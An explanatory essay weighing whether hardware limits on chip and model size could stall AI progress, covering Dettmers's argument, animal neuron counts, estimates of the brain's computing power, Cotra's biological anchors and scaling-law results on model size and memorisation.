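# Could Hardware Limits on Model Size Hold Back AI Progress?

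## What is the argument that hardware limits how capable AI can become?

Some researchers expect progress in artificial intelligence to stall because the chips that run it will stop improving. They argue that an AI system's capability depends on its hardware, much as an animal's intelligence depends on how many neurons it has and how much energy it can feed them. On this view, engineers cannot make AI much more capable without much better hardware. The question matters most to people forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match humans across the full range of mental work.

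### How a model's size becomes a load on a chip

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and researchers usually measure a model's size by how many it has. To train a language model, a program works through a huge body of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

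Chips do arithmetic with transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,250 of them, and Nvidia's Rubin, an AI chip of 2026, has 336 billion. Some of that growth came from using more silicon, so engineers also track transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years with little increase in cost. The engineer Gordon Moore made it in 1965 and revised it in 1975. It describes the industry's record and is not a law of nature, so the trend may not continue.

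A model also needs memory. SRAM is built from transistors on the processor itself, and is fast but takes up a lot of room. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor on a separate chip, and is slower but much denser. AI chips have stacks of DRAM beside the processor, called high-bandwidth memory, which store the model's parameters while it runs.

For example, GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of that year, had 40 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters alone takes nine chips. To produce one token, the chips must fetch every parameter and do about two operations with it, or some 350 billion operations in all. Nine A100s could do that arithmetic in roughly an eighth of a millisecond at peak speed, but fetching the parameters takes about 24 milliseconds, because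 each chip can move only about 1.6 terabytes per second between memory and processor (its memory bandwidth). Operators partly offset this delay by processing many users' requests together, so that one fetch serves them all.

Training takes more computation. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A single A100 running at its peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s would need 32 years to do this, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips.

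### The argument in premises

With those terms in place, the argument is short:

1. An AI system's capability depends on its size, as an animal's intelligence supposedly depends on its neurons.
2. Hardware caps that size.
3. Hardware is ceasing to improve.

Therefore the growth of AI capability will stall.

Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, for example, supports the biological half of the argument. It raises the possibility that adding neurons to the human brain, or speeding up their signals, would soon run into physical limits. But the article attributes those limits to the noisy chemistry neurons use to communicate. Silicon does not share that chemistry, so the comparison can suggest that machines have a limit too, but not where it is.

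The conclusion also doesn't strictly follow from the premises. "Depends on" has to mean that size determines capability, or at least limits it tightly. If a better training method can make a model more capable at the same size, capability can keep rising after size stops growing. The third premise is usually about the individual chip, while the second is about the whole machine, which may contain a hundred thousand chips. The argument therefore has to assume that neither better methods nor more chips can keep capability rising.

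### Dettmers's version

The clearest statement of the argument comes from Tim Dettmers, then a PhD student at the University of Washington and a visiting researcher at Facebook AI Research, with a background in splitting deep learning across many chips. He posted it in about August 2020 in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020), a thread on the discussion site LessWrong where participants drew probability curves for the arrival of human-level AGI. Dettmers wrote that AGI "will be physically impossible with classical computers", meaning non-quantum machines. He was an outlier, as the organisers' summary, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* (2020), gives a vote-weighted median of June 2047 across 14 forecasts.

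The statement is more than six years old, and the view behind it is older. Dettmers (2015) had already compared the brain with deep learning to argue that a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) again starts from the physical reality of computation.

The 2020 version begins with the first premise in a strong form. Intelligence, Dettmers wrote, is all about compute. Energy intake limits the intelligence of mammals, humans included, and he thought the rising compute requirements of AI showed the same pattern. He then listed the boundaries he considered impossible to shift:

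- Nobody can build structures smaller than atoms, so transistors cannot shrink forever.
- A given area of chip can shed only a certain amount of heat, however many switches engineers pack into it.
- The finer the structures that a factory prints with lasers, the more likely it is that they come out flawed.
- Light covers a fixed distance per second, about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, which puts a floor under the delay between distant parts of a machine.
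- The speed of SRAM grows less than proportionally with its size, so a bigger on-chip memory brings a diminishing return.

Dettmers expected chipmakers to reach all of these within a couple of years, while machines were still far short of human processing power. He thought a further increase in capability of about 100 times was realistic, and that anything more was "just wishful thinking".

Capability has no agreed unit, so the most natural reading of Dettmers's factor of 100 is usable computing power. A hundredfold gain is 6.6 doublings, or 13 years of Moore's law at its historical pace. That is hard to reconcile with limits only a couple of years away, unless most of the gain was to come from better chip design. Dettmers also allowed for "another" one to two orders of magnitude from networks that spread better over many chips, such as mixtures of experts, which activate only a few of their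 blocks for each token. If the two gains multiply, his ceiling was 1,000 to 10,000 times above the systems of 2020.

He anticipated the reply that developers can just buy more chips. He argued that because the speed of light is fixed and networks scale badly, adding chips beyond a maximum cluster size reduces the cluster's processing power, and that even in 2020 doubling the number of chips sometimes doubled the training time. He expected chips the size of a whole silicon wafer to bring a large improvement, but not a large enough one. The only way he saw past the limit was quantum computing, which might overtake classical machines around 2035 if the burden of correcting its errors grew slowly enough.

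Two qualifications make Dettmers's statement much milder than its headline. First, he defined AGI as a system that makes no "silly" mistakes and answers as a competent human would. For systems that do make stupid mistakes but solve problems better than humans on average, he said he roughly agreed with Ethan Perez, another researcher in the thread, who gave a one-in-four chance that existing techniques would lead to AGI, with a median date of 2029 if they did. Second, he granted in a follow-up comment that machines could reach superhuman computing power in ways that brains cannot, and might be superior in many respects, but he denied that they would have the full human range. A reader who cares about what AI can do in practice, rather than whether it counts as AGI, could accept the whole statement and still expect very powerful systems.

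### The yardstick behind "far short of human"

The claim that machines will fall far short needs an estimate of what the brain does. In the 2015 post Dettmers put it at no less than 10²¹ FLOP/s, from this product:

86 billion neurons × 200 time steps per second × (10,000 synapses × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5)

The last bracket multiplies the number of branches on each neuron's dendrites (the tree-like fibres that receive signals), about 250, by five recent time steps. The extra 5 beside the synapses is also the number of recent time steps.

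Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, objected to the multiplication. It counts a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, though most synapses are nowhere near most branches. A simulation could process each synapse once and each branch once and pass the totals along, which replaces 2.5 million pairings per neuron with about 10,250 steps. Byrnes would also keep a running record of each neuron's state instead of recombining past time steps 25 ways, and would cut the computation by roughly another factor of ten because most synapses are inactive at any moment. His total was about 50,000 times lower. He presented this as a case against 10²¹, not as his own estimate, and deferred to Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. By Byrnes's summary, the report's various methods mostly gave between 10¹² and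 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

I think a logical point from the comments under Byrnes's post cuts deeper than the arithmetic.

The comments under that post include a more fundamental objection than the arithmetic. The computation needed to simulate a brain is an upper bound on the computation needed to match its abilities, since a machine may do the same job with a method that needs less. To show that AGI is impossible, Dettmers would need a lower bound, which the 2015 calculation cannot provide.

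### Three limits, and two strengths of claim

The claim that hardware limits AI can refer to storage, arithmetic or cost, and one of these can be a limit when the others are not. Storage concerns how many parameters fit in memory that the processor can reach quickly. Arithmetic concerns how many operations the chips can do in the time available. A mixture of experts can have ten times as many total parameters with hardly any change in the arithmetic per token. A developer short of arithmetic can let a training run go on for longer, but a model that does not fit in fast memory is very slow every time anyone uses it.

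Cost, in money and energy, is a separate issue. Dettmers puts the brain at 10²¹ FLOP/s. Matching that at peak speed would take about 3.2 million A100s, which at 400 watts each would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, the output of a large power station. The brain runs on about 20 watts. The chips are far less efficient, but anyone able to pay for them and their power could still do that much arithmetic. Whether so many chips could work usefully on one task is Dettmers's separate point about networks. Another commenter on Byrnes's post observed that physical limits restrict how good a chip can get, but experience and mass production can keep making it cheaper.

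The argument also has a strong and a weak form. The strong claim is that hardware imposes a permanent ceiling, which would require a barrier that no amount of money, redesign or time could overcome. The weak claim is only that progress will slow. If the doubling time in Moore's law stretched from two years to four, a hundredfold gain would take 27 years instead of 13. That would be a serious delay for anyone forecasting AI, but not a ceiling. Dettmers makes the strong claim, and evidence that chips are improving more slowly than before does not establish it.

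Even if hardware does limit AI, the limit could be well above human level or just at it. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, reasons that if the brain falls short of the practical limits of energy efficiency by a factor of a million, hardware could improve by about that much after machines match the brain, perhaps two decades of progress at current rates. If the brain is already close to those limits, hardware would have little room left to improve once machines matched it. In that version of the argument, AGI is still possible, but better hardware could not rapidly take AI far beyond it.

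Transistor density, the figure people cite most often in this debate, is directly relevant to the third premise, that hardware is ceasing to improve. It is irrelevant to the first, because how capability varies with size depends on the learning system, not on silicon. It is at best partly relevant to the second, because parameters are mostly stored in DRAM, which has its own density and its own difficulties, and because the size of the whole machine depends on how many chips its builders can afford and connect. Even if transistor density stopped increasing entirely, anyone making the argument would still have to prove the other two premises.

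## Do brains show that intelligence is capped by the number of neurons?

The first premise of the hardware argument, that capability depends on size, relies on biology. Dettmers's comparison between mammals and AI works only if energy limits how many neurons an animal can have, the number of neurons limits how intelligent it is, and something in a computer serves the same function as a neuron.

### How many neurons do clever animals have?

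Goriely recounts in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that published estimates of the number of neurons in the human brain went from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, then settled on a round 100 billion that nobody could trace to a measurement. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a quicker way to count, the isotropic fractionator. Researchers cut a brain into pieces and grind them up in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They stir the mixture until it is uniform and stain the DNA so that the nuclei glow. They then count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope and scale up to the full volume. To find what share of the nuclei came from neurons, they use an antibody that sticks to neurons' nuclei.

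In 2009 Herculano-Houzel's group reported that four human brains had an average of 86 billion neurons each. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer most closely associated with reasoning and planning, and most of the rest are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Gorillas and orangutans have the next most cortical neurons among primates, about half as many as humans.

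Herculano-Houzel at first proposed that the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined best predicted an animal's cognitive ability. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in one African elephant, three times the human figure. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, and the cortex had only 5.6 billion, despite having twice the mass of a human cortex. The researchers concluded that human cognitive abilities are related to the number of neurons in the cortex, not in the whole brain. That may well be right, but they narrowed the hypothesis after the elephant contradicted the broader version, so the elephant is weaker evidence for the new version than it seems.

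Whales and dolphins could contradict even the narrow version. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used stereology, which means counting cells in small, randomly placed frames on thin slices of brain and scaling up the count. They estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has 37.2 billion neurons in its cortex, almost twice the human number by the same method. In *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit*, Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019) estimated that the killer whale has more cortical neurons than any other mammal.

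Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, tested one of the high whale counts by dissolving half a minke whale's brain. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, where stereology had given 12.8 billion. They attribute the difference to sparse sampling by the earlier researchers, who used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, less than one per counting frame. This explanation is fairly convincing because the two methods roughly agree on the supporting cells, which are much more numerous and easier to sample. However, the new count comes from a single animal, and Herculano-Houzel, a co-author, has a hypothesis at stake.

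| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons, whole brain | Neurons, cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 0.5 kg | 33 billion (estimate) | about 8 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion, or 12.8 billion by stereology |
| Pilot whale | 3.1 to 4.6 kg | no count | 37.2 billion by stereology; about 3 billion predicted from related species |

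Even the human neuron counts are uncertain. Goriely calculates that, with only four brains sampled, the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. The lightest of those brains, at 1,014 grams, had 10 billion more neurons than one of 1,386 grams. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, compares three studies of the cortex in which individuals differed by 100% or more. Some of that variation must be measurement error, but if healthy people really differ twofold in cortical neurons, the count cannot closely determine ability.

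The closest evidence to an experiment comes from guppies bred for large or small brains. The two groups were already known to differ in cognitive tests, and Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number*, found that their number of neurons had changed along with brain size. So having more neurons probably does help. But *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, part of a dispute about the minds of extinct animals, calls the correlation too noisy to infer behaviour from, and neuron counts are an especially poor basis for predictions between distant relatives. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* goes further and objects to treating parts of the brain as onboard computers that differ mainly in capacity.

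### Food as a limit on neurons

There is better evidence that neurons use a lot of energy. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel argued that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain uses about 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts.

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, turned that price into a limit. From 11 primate species they estimated how many kilocalories an animal of a given body mass gets from an hour of feeding on raw food. They then set a day's intake equal to a day's needs:

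H × 25.4 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N

Here H is hours of feeding per day, M is body mass in kilograms and N is the number of neurons in billions. The left side is the energy eaten, and the right side is the energy needed by the body plus that needed by the brain. Because energy needs grow faster with body mass than intake does, a very large animal has little energy left over for its brain. A primate that feeds for eight hours a day can support at most 53 billion neurons, with a body of 24 kilograms. At ten hours, the maximum is 113 billion, with a body of 64 kilograms.

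Gorillas feed for about eight hours a day and sometimes for ten. A human on the same diet would need more than nine hours a day, so Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel think our ancestors could only get enough energy for their brains once they began to cook.

*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio et al., 2016) disputes this. The formula for intake comes from primates that mostly eat plants, and early humans may have eaten more meat and fat. By the paper's equation, a 70-kilogram human with 100 billion neurons who could gather 500 kilocalories an hour would need about six hours a day to get enough food, even with a higher allowance for physical activity. The dates also fit the cooking theory poorly. The earliest clear evidence of controlled fire in the paper's survey dates from about 790,000 years ago, a million years after *Homo erectus*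 appeared with a much larger brain than its predecessors. In the paper's own experiment, mice fed cooked meat got no more energy from it than mice fed raw meat.

Both sides agree on how much energy each neuron uses but disagree about how much energy was available from food. The dispute hardly matters for the hardware argument, because on either account the energy limit on brains rose when the food supply improved. AI developers also need energy, but they can buy more of it.

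### Density and volume in bird brains

Birds face a tighter limit on brain size, because a heavy brain makes flying harder. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted neurons in 28 species. Parrots and songbirds (which include crows) have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Parrots and crows also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the forebrain, which performs many of the functions that the cortex performs in mammals. A macaw has more forebrain neurons than a macaque, even though the macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon. Parrots have between 227 million and 3.14 billion neurons, depending on the species (Lewis, 2016, *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*).

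These birds are also clever. New Caledonian crows make tools, and ravens that notice another animal watching them hide food will come back later and move it. This fits the idea that the number of neurons matters more than brain volume. But Herculano-Houzel acknowledged in Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) that nobody had firmly established the link between neuron count and intelligence.

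Tecumseh Fitch, another co-author, compared the bird brain to a new kind of chip that fits more transistors into less silicon. He explained how bird and mammal brains differ in the University of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* (2016). A mammal's cortex is a sheet of six layers that can only grow sideways. As it grows, its neurons get further apart and need longer, thicker connections, which take up almost half the space in the human cortex. Birds' neurons are arranged in clusters and need fewer long connections. *Bird brains*, a commentary on the counts, suggests that the close packing may also speed up processing. Chip designers keep wires short for similar reasons.

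The number of neurons is density multiplied by volume, and density alone predicts very little. In the grey matter of the cortex, a human has about 21,000 neurons per milligram and a mouse can have 122,000. Across the 251 species in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, density falls as brains get larger. The human cortex still has five times as many neurons as the forebrain of the parrot with the most, because it is much bigger. Similarly, the number of transistors in an AI system depends on their density, the area of each chip and the number of chips. A parrot needs high density because its head is small and it has to fly, but a data centre doesn't have these limits on size and weight.

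Dettmers makes the stronger claim that the brain packs computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer ever will, because heat limits how densely computers can be built and factories struggle to stack memory more than a few layers deep. That is a serious obstacle to building a human-level machine the size of a head. Density matters for a building full of chips only to the extent that distance stops the chips from working together.

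### Is a parameter more like a neuron or a synapse?

An artificial neural network consists of units loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights and adds up the results, and those weights make up most of the network's parameters. A parameter is roughly equivalent to a synapse, the junction through which one neuron influences another, because it sets the strength of a connection and changes with learning.

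A model can look larger or smaller than a brain depending on whether its parameters are compared to neurons or synapses. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, while the largest current models have perhaps 10¹³ parameters. These models therefore have about 100 parameters for every neuron in the brain, up from about two for GPT-3 in 2020, but 10 to 100 times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

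A synapse is clearly a better match for a parameter than a neuron is, but the two still differ considerably. Thomas Bartol and colleagues (2015) measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus and estimated that their sizes could store about 4.7 bits each. If human synapses store the same amount, a human brain's synapses would hold roughly 60 to 600 terabytes, against 20 terabytes for 10¹³ parameters at two bytes each. That narrows the gap in storage to between 3 and 30 times. But a real neuron does far more than add up its inputs. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, needed a network of five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of one simulated cortical neuron. Some of that complexity may be unnecessary for thinking, but nobody knows how much.

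Counting parts also leaves out how fast they work. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at most about 100 metres per second, while chips switch billions of times a second. A brain needs a physical synapse for every connection, but a chip can fetch millions of parameters in turn and run them through the same circuit. The number of synapses should therefore be compared with the number of parameters in memory, not the number of transistors on a processor.

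Brains also have much less experience to learn from than large language models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words before adolescence, and GPT-3's training text was thousands of times longer. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so their brain has at least 100,000 synapses for every second of life, whereas GPT-3 had nearly two tokens of text for every parameter. Perhaps brains need so many connections partly because they have to learn from so little. If so, a model trained on far more data could reach a similar level with fewer parameters than a brain has synapses, at least on subjects that people have written a lot about.

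A trained model is also easy to copy. Its developer can run the same parameters on thousands of machines at once, whereas every human brain has to learn to read from scratch. Even if hardware limits kept each model smaller than a human brain, the number of trained copies could keep growing.

### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Comparing operations per second avoids the question of what a parameter is, but it requires other guesses. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) started with the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its job unusually well. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Moravec knew from robot vision that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per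 second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

This was a very good forecast of hardware. A single A100 from 2020 can do three times that many operations per second, although these operations are simpler and more specialised than the instructions Moravec had in mind. The weak point is the last multiplication, which assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per gram as the retina.

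Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the Open Philanthropy report that Byrnes deferred to, compared several methods. The main one counts signals at synapses:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina, as Moravec had, and used the brain's energy consumption to estimate an upper limit. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there was a less than 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. Dettmers's figure of *at least* 10²¹ is therefore at the far end of what Carlsmith considered plausible. The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is still huge, running from about a thirtieth of the peak speed of one A100 to that of about 320 of them.

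### What happened when a forecaster relied on the brain

The best-known forecast based on these numbers is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take, with 2020 methods, to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She then estimated when somebody could afford to train it, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. She started from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and allowed ten times more because she assumed human engineers would build something less efficient than a brain.

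The computation needed to train a machine can't be estimated from the brain's speed alone, so Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest was all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which she extrapolated from how the computation needed to train neural networks grows with their size. The resulting median date was around 2050.

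The lowest and highest anchors are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, and biology did little to narrow that range. Google's language model PaLM passed 10²⁴ FLOP of training in 2022 without becoming anything like a human adult, so a brain's lifetime of computation was evidently not enough with the methods of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already objected to the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount one needs tells us almost nothing about the amount the other needs. The essayist Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in 2022 and left open whether the anchors worked.

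By 2026, when Alexander returned to the question, a date in the 2050s looked far too late. He found that the scaling laws Cotra relied on had mostly held and that most of her other inputs were about right. Her big mistake was underestimating the speed of algorithmic progress. She had assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. The only study she had, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI, found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition, and she rounded towards slower progress. Alexander thinks that rounding the other way would still have given a date much too late. Researchers at Epoch AI later put the halving time for language models at about eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000.

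A single wrong number may not be the full explanation. When Cotra brought her own median forward to about 2040 in 2022, she changed several assumptions, and she attributed the changes more to further thought than to events. The model had enough adjustable parts to give quite different dates. But the main error counts against the hardware argument, because better methods achieved far more with the same computation than Cotra expected.

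The brain is still useful as a rough scale. Current models seem to have perhaps 3 to 100 times less storage than a human brain, depending on how one counts. For the brain's arithmetic, Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a sensible first guess, and four A100s already reach it. Showing that hardware caps intelligence would require a lower bound on the arithmetic needed, which Dettmers's calculation could not provide, and proof that hardware cannot reach that bound.

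## How much does a model's capability depend on its size?

AI researchers can test the first premise by training models of different sizes and comparing them, rather than relying on an analogy with brains. Their experiments suggest that a model's size limits how many facts it knows much more than it limits how well it reasons.

### A scaling law from 2022

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers score it by its loss, the average of −ln(p) over a body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model with a loss of 1.97 does as well, on average, as one that always narrows the next token down to about seven equally likely options (e^1.97 ≈ 7.2).

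In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell predictably as models grew. They advised developers with ten times more training compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. Developers followed this advice for about two years and trained most large models of the time on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. Dettmers made his 2020 forecast in that period, when increasing size looked like the main way to make models more capable.

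Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the advice. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. Because these penalties are added together, more data reduces only the third term and can't remove the penalty for size.

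Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Because it was trained on more data, Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks despite being a quarter of the size. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

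Their formula contained a mistake, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the formula didn't fit them. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the constants too coarsely. The refitted version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

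Suppose that hardware had frozen all models at Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters in 2022, but developers could keep adding text. The two versions of the formula, using the original team's unrounded constants for the first, give these losses:

| Training tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 14 trillion | 1.852 | 1.931 |
| 140 trillion | 1.817 | 1.913 |
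| 1,400 trillion | 1.798 | 1.905 |
| Unlimited | 1.779 | 1.899 |

The last row is the floor created by the size cap, meaning the lowest loss the model could reach with unlimited data. With the refitted constants, size accounts for 52% of Chinchilla's avoidable loss (the part above E), compared with 37% with the original ones, so the correction makes a size cap look more restrictive. The model approaches its floor slowly, because each tenfold increase in data removes only a little over half of the remaining gap, and 1,400 trillion tokens is probably more text than the public web contains.

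A developer who could change the size would do better. It takes the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 140 trillion tokens as to train 700 billion parameters on 14 trillion. But by the refitted formula, the larger model reaches a loss of 1.886, which the smaller one couldn't match even with unlimited data. Freezing the size would slow progress considerably without stopping it. With 100 times Chinchilla's compute, a model frozen at 70 billion parameters would reach the same loss as about 16 times the compute would achieve if size could grow too.

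The formula is now mostly of historical interest, since it describes models of up to 16 billion parameters that use every parameter for each token, but its main lesson still holds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found errors of up to 15% in the model sizes the original team had used, but correcting them hardly changed the result. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traced much of the disagreement with Kaplan to how each group set up its training runs. Tuning the settings separately for each model size gave results close to Hoffmann's.

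*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers now want models that are cheaper to run, so they train small models for much longer. Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. By the refitted formula, about 85% of that model's avoidable loss comes from its size.

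### How much a parameter can store

A model's size also limits how much it can remember. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this in *Physics of Language Models* by training models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random, so a model could not guess one detail from another and had to store them all. One person's details contain about 47 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy in recalling the details to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored.

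Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models of many shapes and sizes could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when training covered each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 repetitions, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of about four million people. A model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

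In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount memorised rose as the researchers added data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of a parameter's bits don't hold retrievable data.

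The two figures differ partly because Morris and colleagues counted any improvement in predicting an exact string, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could learn from varied wordings and use to answer questions. The lower figure is probably the better estimate of how much useful knowledge a model can store. By either figure, current models store less relative to the brain than their size in memory suggests. At 3.6 bits each, 10¹³ parameters hold 4.5 terabytes of information but occupy 20 terabytes of memory. A human brain's synapses would then store 13 to 130 times as much, although nobody knows how much of a synapse's capacity is usable.

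Real models probably store less than these maximums. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text, the model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Labelling the useful text with its source reduced the loss to a factor of two. They also found that cutting a trained model's precision to 8 bits per parameter did no harm, but cutting it to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. Models trained at low precision from the start may lose less.

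### Why facts need more room than reasoning

A model can't use general knowledge to work out when a minor museum opened, so it has to store the year, which takes about 9 bits if the plausible range is 500 years. Arithmetic doesn't require storing every answer. A table of every sum of two ten-digit numbers would have about 10²⁰ entries, but a child can learn a method for adding them that fits on one page. Better training can help a model find a more compact method, but it can't shrink a list of unrelated facts below its information content.

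Limited storage may also push models to learn general methods. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters could store about one bit for every 500 tokens it read. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised specifics until they reached capacity, and only then started to replace them with reusable patterns.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as founding years and the work of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points. Newer models scored little better than older ones of the same size, with an estimated improvement of 0.13 points a month that was statistically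 indistinguishable from zero. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require reasoning, models of a given size improved by about 2 points a month.

Li's test is biased towards finding that size matters, because Li graded the questions by which of six increasingly large models could answer them and discarded those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. But scores on SimpleQA, a separate test of factual recall, also barely improved over time at a fixed size, though Li had only ten models to compare. The theoretical reason for expecting this result is strong too, so the finding is probably right even if the 91% figure is too high.

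### The same scores from fewer parameters

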